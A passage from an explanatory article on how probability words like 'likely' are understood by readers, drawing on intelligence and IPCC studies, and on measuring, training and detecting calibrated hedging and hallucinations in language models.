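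Researchers at the US National Intelligence University reported in a 2019 paper that senior officials had complained they couldn't tell what confidence levels meant. In 2013 a deputy director ordered that the most important intelligence products state likelihood and confidence separately, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote the change into its 2015 directive. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, which suggests that the rule had not ended the confusion.

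Part of the difficulty is that the two ratings aren't independent. In an example from the same paper, analysts judge with moderate confidence that a country called Sylvania "probably will invade" its neighbour. That makes sense, but it would be nonsense to judge with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. Low confidence therefore limits how far a probability can sensibly be from the middle of the scale, unless background knowledge already makes the event very likely or very unlikely.

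Some experts who write with these scales also mix the likelihood and confidence ratings. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked contributors to the IPCC's reports what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely". The experts gave wider ranges when the same word came with "medium confidence" rather than "high confidence". The IPCC's table gives each word a single range, whatever the confidence, though widening the range is reasonable because weaker evidence leaves more room for the probability to be off. Kause and colleagues also cite interviews by Janzwood in which some IPCC authors treated the two scales as interchangeable. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood notes that critics have found the distinctions between the IPCC's scales unclear, and that the panel had not updated its framework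 since 2010.

Readers have even less chance of separating likelihood from confidence. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence out. "Likely" on its own is therefore supposed to imply good evidence, but only someone who has read the guidance would know that.

### What readers do with a key

Several experiments have tested whether readers give the words on a scale their official meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por had people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on the probability words. One group saw only the sentences, a second could consult the IPCC's table at any time, and a third saw the official range beside each word. Even the estimates of people who could consult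 the table differed significantly from the official meanings. The group that saw the ranges beside the words came closest.

Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with a nationally representative American sample. According to Wintle and colleagues, the average estimates were 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", only 10 points apart, although the official bands have 33 points between them. Estimates for words at the ends of a scale will inevitably drift somewhat towards the middle. If "virtually certain" starts at 99%, nearly every mistake will be too low. That can't explain an average of 54% for "likely", because there is plenty of room for mistakes above 54%.

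*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the design of the largest study, from 2014, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" and gave a best estimate of the probability, with a lower and an upper limit. Half the design offered the translation table separately, and the other half put the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the range in the sentence reduced this error and made the words' meanings more similar across languages.

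Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on ICD 203 with 924 people, just over half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats: the word alone, a link to the table, a range that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, or a range in brackets. All results below are the share of people's best estimates that fell inside the official band.

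| Study | Scale | Word alone | Key available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Budescu and colleagues, 2014 | IPCC | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues | ICD 203 | 59% | 64% (link), 65% (hover) | 82% |

A range beside the word helped in every study, but a separate key made almost no difference. Scores were much higher for ICD 203 than for the IPCC's scale in every format. ICD 203's bands probably explain some of the difference, because they don't overlap and because "likely" covers 55–80%, which includes the 73% that Wintle's participants gave on average. The participants had also signed up in advance to hear about a research project, so they may have been more careful than people in a national survey.

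The obvious reason the key failed is that people didn't open it. In the 2014 study, participants clicked on the link for only about one statement in eight. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the group with the link used it, for an average of two of the eight statements, so the group as a whole again used it for about one statement in eight. Hovering takes less effort, but only 46% reported doing it, for an average of 4.5 statements. These participants had been told about the feature, and their whole task was to say what the words meant, so ordinary readers would presumably look less often.

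Wintle and colleagues also measured how far each reader's whole range overlapped with the official one, dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges. If ODNI's "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader says 1–15%, the overlap is 10 points and the span is 19, so the score is 53%. The word alone scored 32%, the link 39%, the hover 40% and the brackets 66%. Among people who had used the link or the hover at least once, the scores were 44% for the link and 49% for the hover. Those are still well below the score for the brackets, though these people had looked up only some of the words.

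The measure gives low scores to readers who interpret a term narrowly. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% is within the official range of 55–80% but scores only 40%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data in 2021 with a measure that would give this reader 100%. Agreement was higher in every format, but the brackets did as well relative to the other formats as they had under the original measure.

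In their own experiment, also from 2021, Mandel and Irwin tested a scale used by NATO in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They analysed answers from 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Everyone saw the scale first, though some saw a version without the numbers. They then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians that gave the likelihood as a word, a numerical range or both. With the word alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. Many participants had answered 50%. Without those participants, both medians fell inside the official ranges.

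The wording of the forecast may have encouraged those answers. Participants read that it was likely, or unlikely, that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, and in the word-only version "half" was the only number in the sentence. So the experiment may exaggerate how badly people confuse the two words. The other main result was that a range alone conveyed the probability as well as a range with a word, and this doesn't depend on comparing "likely" with "unlikely".

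### "Likely" read three ways

Suppose an IPCC author thinks there is an 85% chance that a coastal road will flood regularly by 2050. The author writes that regular flooding is "likely", which officially means a chance above 66%. Each of the 25 members of the town council will vote to raise the road if they think the chance is above 60%.

Without a key, the councillors have only their own sense of the word. If they resemble the Americans in the 2012 survey, their average estimate will be about 54%, and many will vote to leave the road as it is. A key at the back of the report will change little, because few of them will turn to it. In the 2014 study, about 38% of estimates for "likely" fell inside the official band when the table was available, which would be nine or ten of the councillors.

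If the sentence reads "likely (greater than 66%)", the same study suggests that about 48% of readers, or 12 of the 25 councillors, would give an estimate inside the band. The other 13 would still give one outside it, even with the definition in front of them. Some of them may distrust the forecast and give their own opinion instead of the author's. The wording "greater than" may also contribute. Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and colleagues in which people's estimates were drawn less to the middle when the range stated both ends, as in "66–100%".

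Even a reader who understood the third version perfectly could not work out that the author's estimate was 85%, because the range defines the word "likely" and is the same for every finding the author describes that way. The council would have learned more if the author had written "about 85%".

### Moving the bands to where readers put the words

An organisation could change its scale to match its readers instead of teaching them the scale. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) develops ways of doing this from survey answers. In the simplest, people see each phrase without context and give their best estimate of the probability it means. The boundary between "likely" and "very likely" is then the number that people give equally often for both.

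Ho and colleagues built such a scale from the American answers in the 2014 study and tested it on the British and Australian ones. Budescu reports that about 40% of estimates fell inside the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The 2014 study found about the same improvement from putting the range in the sentence, but the new scale requires nothing from the reader. The IPCC's bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much too narrow and too close to the ends of the scale. British intelligence officials claim to have followed a similar principle, choosing ranges that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Yet their list includes "realistic possibility", the phrase on which people varied most in Kucharski's quiz.

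Part of the improvement comes from the scoring. A wider band counts more answers as agreeing with it, even if readers understand the author no better. If "very likely" meant anything from 50% to 100%, nearly every reader would count as agreeing, and the term would be almost useless. Ho and colleagues avoid this extreme because their bands have to share the scale without overlapping, but wider bands at the ends still make the terms less precise. Budescu gives 60–85% as a possible range for "likely". "Very likely" would then have to start at 85%, so a finding with a 14% chance of being wrong could get the same label as one with a 6% chance. Under the IPCC's present definition, a "very likely" finding has at most a 10% chance of being wrong.

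This matters most to people who deal with rare disasters, for whom 1% and 5% are very different risks. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, but warn that readers may struggle to distinguish more than seven categories. They built their own reader-based scale from 809 people's answers, and it was fairly close to ICD 203, with somewhat wider bands in the middle and at the ends. American intelligence agencies would therefore gain less from moving their bands than the IPCC would.

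Budescu recommends that the IPCC combine the two remedies by moving its bands, stopping them from overlapping and always printing a range beside the word. Authors who knew more could narrow the range for a particular finding, for example to "likely (65–75%)".

### A fixed vocabulary for an AI system

None of these experiments tested an AI system marking its own claims either, so any lesson for chatbots is an inference.

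A developer could easily give a chatbot a fixed vocabulary, so that a confidence of 70% always becomes "likely", and explain the scale on a help page. The evidence suggests that hardly anyone would read the help page, and that showing the definition when readers hover over the word would work only slightly better. Readers would keep using their own meanings. They would still learn roughly which claims are more likely than others, as they already do from ordinary English.

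A fixed scale would mainly help whoever checks the system, even if readers never learn the scale. If "likely" always means 55–80%, then of 1,000 claims with that word, between 550 and 800 should be true. A developer who finds that 900 are true knows the system is too cautious, and one who finds 400 knows it is overconfident. Nobody can run this check on a system that uses "likely", "probably" and "I think" interchangeably.

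Readers need to see the number in the sentence. A chatbot could print the official range, as in "likely (55–80%)", but Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may mistake the definition of the word for the uncertainty about the particular claim. A system that starts from a confidence score can avoid this by printing the rounded score instead. A Canadian intelligence unit set a precedent between 2004 and 2011 by writing judgments such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers looked like scientific measurements, but then got used to them. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976 but later dropped the experiment.

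Readers could easily confuse likelihood with confidence in a chatbot's answers too. "I'm fairly confident that rain is likely" contains both a chance of rain and a judgment of the evidence, and a reader may merge them into one vague impression. ODNI's rule suggests putting them in separate sentences. ODNI's experience suggests that some confusion would remain, but the sentence about the evidence can at least give a reason, such as that the forecast is old, which a bare "moderate confidence" does not.

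Kent noticed a related problem with using two hedges on the same claim. "We believe" and "likely" both stood for about 75% on the 1964 list, so a reader who took "we believe it is likely" literally would multiply them and get about 56%, which is almost never what the writer means. Kent thought only the second phrase should affect the odds, but readers couldn't be expected to know this. A chatbot that writes "I think it's probably 6.1 million" could be misread the same way, and dropping one of the hedges would prevent that.

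## What makes a mark accurate

The word "likely" would mislead readers whenever a system attached it to the wrong claims, even if everyone agreed on what it means. Researchers measure the accuracy of marks in four main ways, and a system can do well on any one of them and fail the other three. In tests of models from 2025 and early 2026, the best models could translate a given probability into a sensible word but were much worse at choosing words that matched their own confidence.

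### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort claims into bins by the confidence the system gave them. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compute like this:

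$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{share true in bin } m - \text{average confidence in bin } m \rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims and $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$. Suppose a system assigns 95% confidence to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 60% confidence to 40 claims, of which 20 are true. The first bin is off by 5 points (95% stated, 90% true) and the second by 10 (60% stated, 50% true), so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

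The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, 20 of the 26 false claims have the lower score, and 54 of the 74 true claims have the higher one. A random pair is therefore in the right order 56% of the time and tied 38% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.75.

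The system imagined earlier, which gives 95% to every true claim and 90% to every false one, has an AUROC of 1. If 80 of its 100 claims are true, its calibration error is 22 points when 90% and 95% fall in separate bins. If they fall in the same bin, the average confidence is 94%, the share true is 80%, and the error shrinks to 14 points, because underconfidence on the true claims offsets some of the overconfidence on the false ones. Calibration errors from studies with different bins are therefore only roughly comparable.

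### Faithfulness

Most recent studies of faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its confidence, use a score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, explain how it works. The researchers ask a model the same question many times, and take its confidence in a claim to be the share of answers that don't contradict it. Another model then rates how sure the claim sounds, using a scale that comes from human readings of probability words. For an answer with $k$ claims, where claim $i$ has confidence $c_i$ and sounds $d_i$ sure, the score is

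$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lvert d_i - c_i\rvert$$

If a model's text presents a date as certain, but only six of ten repeated answers are compatible with that date, the claim's score is 0.6.

A model that is confident about most things could get a high average by never hedging. To prevent this, the researchers sort answers into ten bins by confidence and weight the bins equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, because confidence averages one half across the bins. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

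The equal weighting also lets a model score fairly well without telling readers anything useful. A model that called every claim an even chance would be off by 25 points on average and score about 0.75. A score in the 0.70s is therefore less impressive than it looks, unless the model also varies its wording.

The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, its confidence is 100%, so stating the date as certain is scored as perfectly faithful.

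### Calibration as the reader receives it

Readers see only a word and supply their own number, so what matters to them is how far that number is from the share of such claims that are true. For each word $w$, let $n_w$ be the number of claims that carry it, $t_w$ the share of those claims that are true, and $r_w$ the probability readers assign to the word. Then

$$\text{readers' error} = \sum_{w} \frac{n_w}{n}\,\lvert t_w - r_w \rvert$$

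Suppose a model marks 100 claims "likely" and 90 are true, but readers take the word to mean 70%. If the model uses "likely" to mean 90%, it is well calibrated, but its readers still underestimate the claims' accuracy by 20 percentage points. They expect 30 errors where there are 10, so they will distrust or check more of these claims than they need to. People take "very likely" to mean about 85% on average, so switching to that phrase would cut the gap to 5 points.

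The formula uses an average reader, so it can understate individual readers' errors when they disagree, as they do about every common probability word. If 70 of the 100 claims were true and two readers took "likely" to mean 55% and 85%, their average of 70% would give a perfect score, though each reader would be off by 15 percentage points.

The next table shows four invented systems, each with 100 claims and only one of the four properties. All errors are in percentage points.

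| Only property it has | Model confidence | Wording, and how readers take it | True claims | Calibration error | AUROC | Gap between wording and confidence | Readers' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 80% for every claim | No hedge (100%) | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 50% for true claims, 40% for false ones | No hedge (100%) | 50 | 45 | 1.0 | 55 | 50 |
| Faithfulness | 95% for every claim | "Almost certain" (95%) | 60 | 35 | 0.5 | 0 | 35 |
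| Calibration for readers | 95% for every claim | "Likely" (70%) | 70 | 25 | 0.5 | 25 | 0 |

Faithful wording is safe for readers only when the system's confidence is well calibrated. In the last row, the system is overconfident by 25 points, but its wording understates its confidence by the same amount, so readers end up with the right number by accident. If a developer made the wording faithful without fixing the confidence, the system would write "almost certain" and readers would be 25 points too confident.

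### Whether models use their words steadily

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models do this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 question datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They again estimated each model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly, then averaged that confidence over all the sentences in a dataset that contained a given phrase. For example, if "I think" appears in three sentences in which the model's confidence is 70%, 80% and 90%, the phrase's value for that dataset is 80%.

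Liu and Cohan then checked how well these values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrases. The predictions were off by 8 to 16 points on average, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and by 12 to 29 points when they came from a different one. GPT-5's error grew from 11 to 26 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 8 to 12.

The error grows because a phrase's value changes with the difficulty of the questions. In seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6. If "I think" goes with 90% confidence in an easy quiz and 65% in a hard one, someone who learned its meaning from the easy quiz will be 25 points off on the hard one. Phrase values would shift in this way if a model's choice of hedges depended little on its confidence, because each phrase's value would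 follow the average for the dataset.

The narrow spread of values is further evidence of this. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' values was between 8% and 29% of their average, even though the model's confidence in single sentences generally ran from 0 to 100%. For an average of 80%, that is a standard deviation of about 6 to 23 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the narrowest spreads, which probably helps explain its small errors. If all of a model's phrases have values close to 90%, a guess of 90% will seldom be far off.

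Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a steady order across datasets when the absence of a hedge was counted as a phrase. Liu and Cohan ranked the phrases by value in each dataset and compared the rankings, and the correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they removed unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also fell for two of the three other models they list and stayed the same for the third, which was the smallest.

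A single item can raise the average rank correlation. Suppose a model uses three hedges whose order changes at random from one dataset to the next, so their average rank correlation is zero. If unhedged sentences are added as a fourth item and always have the highest confidence, the average rises to 0.6, although the order of the hedges is still random.

So readers can learn something about these models' confidence from whether a hedge is present, but much less from whether the hedge is "perhaps" or "probably". Liu and Cohan also told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that telling a model this brings the confidence people infer from its wording closer to its actual confidence. Here it narrowed the spread of values in all four models, which made the phrases even harder to tell apart.

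### Whether models' words mean what people's words mean

When asked what a probability word means, models usually give an answer close to a human one. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models about 11 expressions and compared the answers with human averages collected by Mosteller and Youtz. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave somewhat higher numbers for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. If models use these words in their writing the same way they interpret them, their hedges will sound more doubtful than they should. For example, if a model calls a drug side effect "unlikely" because it estimates the chance at 25%, a patient may take that to mean 19%.

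Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models translate consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the starting number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Some error is inevitable because GPT-5.5 used only 15 distinct values. Each value has to cover a range of about 6.7 points, and the average distance from the middle of a range is a quarter of its length, or 1.7 points. A model that always answered 50 would miss by 25 points on average, and four of the smaller models did worse.

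Models can also start from a probability that another program has calculated. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 predicted probabilities, for example for a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models had to pick one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and the runner-up, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78.

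This score, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call calibration, mostly measures whether a model's phrases are in the right order. It counts how often a stronger phrase goes with a higher number and subtracts points for phrases the model never uses. A model that called a 95% chance "likely" and a 60% chance "unlikely" could still score well. The researchers therefore also compared the phrases with published ranges, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

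The models did much worse when they had to describe how certain a prediction was, judging by how widely the 100 numbers were scattered. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. The low scores were partly due to the task. For events with roughly even odds, the standard deviation was about 7 points in the most scattered lists and 1.6 points in the least scattered, and neighbouring levels among the least scattered differed by only a tenth of a point. Calling nearly all of these predictions "somewhat certain", as many models did, is defensible. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. A developer who already has good probabilities could reasonably let a strong model put them into words, but should not rely on it to describe how certain those probabilities are.

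Hedging is harder for models when they are answering questions themselves, because nobody gives them the probability. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan and colleagues used a table of the numerical values people assigned to 115 hedging expressions, based on an average of 336 ratings per expression from earlier studies. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to hedge while answering questions, looked up the hedges in the table, and tested whether the values separated right answers from wrong ones. The values did this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems, where an AUROC of 0.41 meant that its wrong answers tended to sound more certain than its right ones.

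Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with values fitted to each model. Their method looks for the numbers that best predict which answers are correct. If every answer contained one hedge, the best value for "likely" would simply be the share of "likely" answers that were right, so 90 right answers out of 100 would give 90%. For answers with several hedges, the method averages the values. It also nudges similarly spelled phrases towards each other, because rare phrases supply little evidence of their own. The refitted values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the arithmetic problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

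| Phrase | Human value | Refitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

The last two rows probably don't show what GPT-4o generally means by these phrases. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same refitted value, which suggests that the method had few examples of each. The 0% for "likely" may come from a handful of wrong answers. The table shows that human values can fit a model badly, but it is too limited to serve as a dictionary. Even a good dictionary would mainly help software that reads the model's answers. People can't learn a separate dictionary for every model, so a system would have to use the dictionary to replace each hedge with a phrase that means the right thing to them.

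Tao and colleagues came closer to measuring the readers' error. They paid people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, trained a small program to predict the ratings, and used it to score models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if unsure cut its calibration error from 54 points to 20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5, whose error stayed at 47 points and whose AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.53.

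Actual readers would probably be further off than these figures suggest. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for their confidence level, which removes much of the disagreement between readers. A refusal to answer also counts as zero confidence in the AUROC figures, so some of Claude Sonnet 4's improvement may have come from refusing more often.

It isn't clear whether models express confidence more accurately in words or in percentages. On the same questions, GPT-5 separated right answers from wrong ones far better when it stated a percentage than when it used words, with an AUROC of 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4's percentages did no better than chance. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, which used multiple-choice questions in seven languages, hedging words were better calibrated than stated percentages.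 The models' internal probabilities for the answer options were better calibrated than either, so some information is lost when a model puts its confidence into words or numbers.

The same paper found that readers' error can depend on the language. Native speakers rated how confident an AI system sounded in hedged answers. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the most doubtful answers higher than most other speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain answers lower. Each language had only seven to ten raters, and GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges separately in each, so the differences could come from the phrases as much as from the readers. Either way, a developer who tunes hedges for English readers can't assume they will work in Japanese.

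### Training models to hedge accurately

Developers can also train a model to choose better hedges. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases the training target on readers, defining a model as well calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. For instance, a doctor who reads an AI-written case note should be able to assign the right probability to each diagnosis.

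Band and colleagues trained their model in two steps. They first had a model write many paragraphs in answer to the same request, and had another model merge them into one, with hedges that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs credited a song to one band and 5% to another, the merged paragraph would give both with suitable levels of confidence. Training on these merged paragraphs taught the model to hedge within longer texts.

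In the second step, the model wrote a paragraph, and a stand-in for the reader used it to forecast the answer to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the correct answer. This reward is highest on average when the forecast matches the true probability. Suppose a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. A text that leads the reader to forecast 60% earns 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average, while one that leads to a forecast of 90% earns −0.98. Overstating the case raises the reward slightly when the diagnosis is right but lowers it much more when the diagnosis is wrong.

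Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It became significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and was about equally accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which were not part of the training. This approach can also correct for what readers think words mean. If the stand-in treated "likely" as 70%, training would favor a stronger phrase for a 90% chance. Real readers benefit only to the extent that they interpret words as the stand-in does.

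Eikema and colleagues aimed instead for faithfulness, which a model can learn without being given correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions and measured the model's confidence in each answer by how well it agreed with the others. They had another model rewrite each answer with a hedge from a fixed list, such as "likely" for confidence between 55% and 70%, and trained the original model on the results. With the hedges worked into the sentences, the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, a small open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express uncertainty, without this training, had raised it only to 0.58. Across three sets of questions and two ways of adding the hedge, the share of correct answers fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

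The gain is real, since the trained model used hedges from across the whole scale. But 0.78 is barely above the 0.75 a model could get by calling everything an even chance, so the score alone makes the improvement hard to judge. Some of the hedges were also strange. For more than half of one set of questions, the model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible". Such low confidence was appropriate, since it got only 22% of them right. But someone who asks who directed a film and reads that it is almost impossible that a certain person did may take the sentence as a denial rather than a poor guess, so "I don't know" would be clearer.

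Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop a model from being confidently wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, training for faithfulness teaches it to sound sure of that answer. Band and colleagues' reward would penalize the model for sounding sure, but it requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for many of the things people ask chatbots about.

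A developer can also correct a model's hedges after it answers, without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an answer's hedges to match a confidence score. It did consistently better than prompting across the models and benchmarks in the paper. But its results can only be as good as that score, and the most reliable score tested required asking the model the same question several times, which takes a lot of computation.

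### How far this applies to current models

Many of these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Petridis and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested GPT-5.4. The newest models in Liu and Cohan's study were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Tao and colleagues mostly used models from 2025, and the refitted table covers GPT-4o, from 2024. The training experiments used small models that were much less capable than the best of their time.

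Some of the problems will probably shrink as models improve. Larger models were generally better at translating between numbers and words, and their phrases were more consistent across datasets. But in Liu and Cohan's results, larger models did not distinguish more clearly between their hedges, so there is less reason to expect that problem to go away by itself.

A model can also improve greatly at answering questions without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first among the models tested on the factual recall part of the AA-Omniscience benchmark. It ranked only 15th on another part, which measures how often a model declines or admits ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong, while another answers 60 correctly,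 declines 20 and gets 20 wrong. The first makes half as many errors, but the second is better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. The ranking doesn't measure calibration or show whether Claude Fable 5 hedged its wrong answers.

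## How a system finds the claims to mark

Before a system can mark a claim, it needs an estimate of how likely that claim is to be wrong. Researchers get these estimates from the probabilities of the words the model wrote, the consistency of its answers when it is asked again, the confidence it states, or its internal activity. None of these methods checks the claim against an outside source, so they all have trouble detecting a falsehood that the model produces every time.

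### Probabilities of the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, so a system can get the probability of the chosen token without extra computation. A low probability means the model could easily have written something else.

A phrase may get a low probability only because the model could have worded the same fact differently. Suppose a model would give Paraguay's population as "6.1 million" 40% of the time, "6,109,644" 30% of the time and "just over six million" the other 30%. Each wording is fairly improbable, but all three state the same fact. Dates, names and technical terms often get low probabilities even when they are right. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "born in 1879 in Ulm", an unlikely string of words that states a well-documented fact about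 Albert Einstein.

Word probabilities work much better when the whole answer is one short fact than when it is long. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, token entropy separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC was 0.74 for names, dates and other details in long answers.

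### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can also repeat the question and see whether the answers agree, as researchers do when they measure faithfulness. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two well-known versions. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, looks for contradictions between a sentence and the other answers. Semantic entropy, also from 2023, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and computes

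$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The three ways of writing Paraguay's population all fall into one group, so $H$ is 0. If half the answers said 6.1 million and half said 7 million, $H$ would be 0.69. Counting each wording separately would get this backwards, because the three harmless variants have an entropy of 1.09.

Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Long answers are also hard to compare because a second biography of the same person may not mention the claim. *IUQ* (2026) addresses this by having another model write a short question about each claim. It also reports that models make up facts to stay consistent with what they have already written, which is a good reason to ask about a claim without including its original paragraph.

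### The model's own report

Asking the model how sure it is takes little computation. A developer can request a percentage or a hedge, or can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The True/False check takes one extra run over the text.

The results vary a lot. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) got AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.73 this way on questions about company accounts. Zhang and colleagues got 0.53 from Qwen3-14B, which answered "True" for 93.8% of claims. Hedging words are a weak signal because, as Liu and Cohan found, models use different hedges at nearly the same level of confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that stated confidence is mostly a yes-or-no test of whether the output looks plausible, at least for the models and task in that paper. A classifier reading those models' internal activity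 could detect calculations that had started from corrupted input.

### A classifier that reads internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the text is right. Wang's probe averages the hidden states over an answer to get a list $\bar{h}$ of about 4,000 numbers, and computes

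$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training on answers already graded right or wrong sets $w$ and $b$. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation.

Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies don't usually give to outsiders. Obeso and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running other models' text through an open model and using a probe trained on that open model to find errors. This usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

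Some probes score each claim separately. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) introduces small add-on networks that do this by reading a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. *Gaokerena* (2026), which applies the method to a Persian medical model, explains that for training, every token in a false claim is labeled 1, every token in a supported claim is labeled 0, and punctuation, headings and other filler get no label.

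High scores for such detectors warrant scepticism. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 methods and found that four of six popular test collections put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a program that only compared wordings, without access to any model, scored 0.98. On a collection without this flaw, two probes trained on labelled answers still reached about 0.91, while the methods that needed no labels were near chance. On another, where models had to stick to supplied source passages, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that ordinary output confidence beat probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. So probes can work well, but a good result on one kind of text is weak evidence that they will work on another.

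### Splitting a passage into claims

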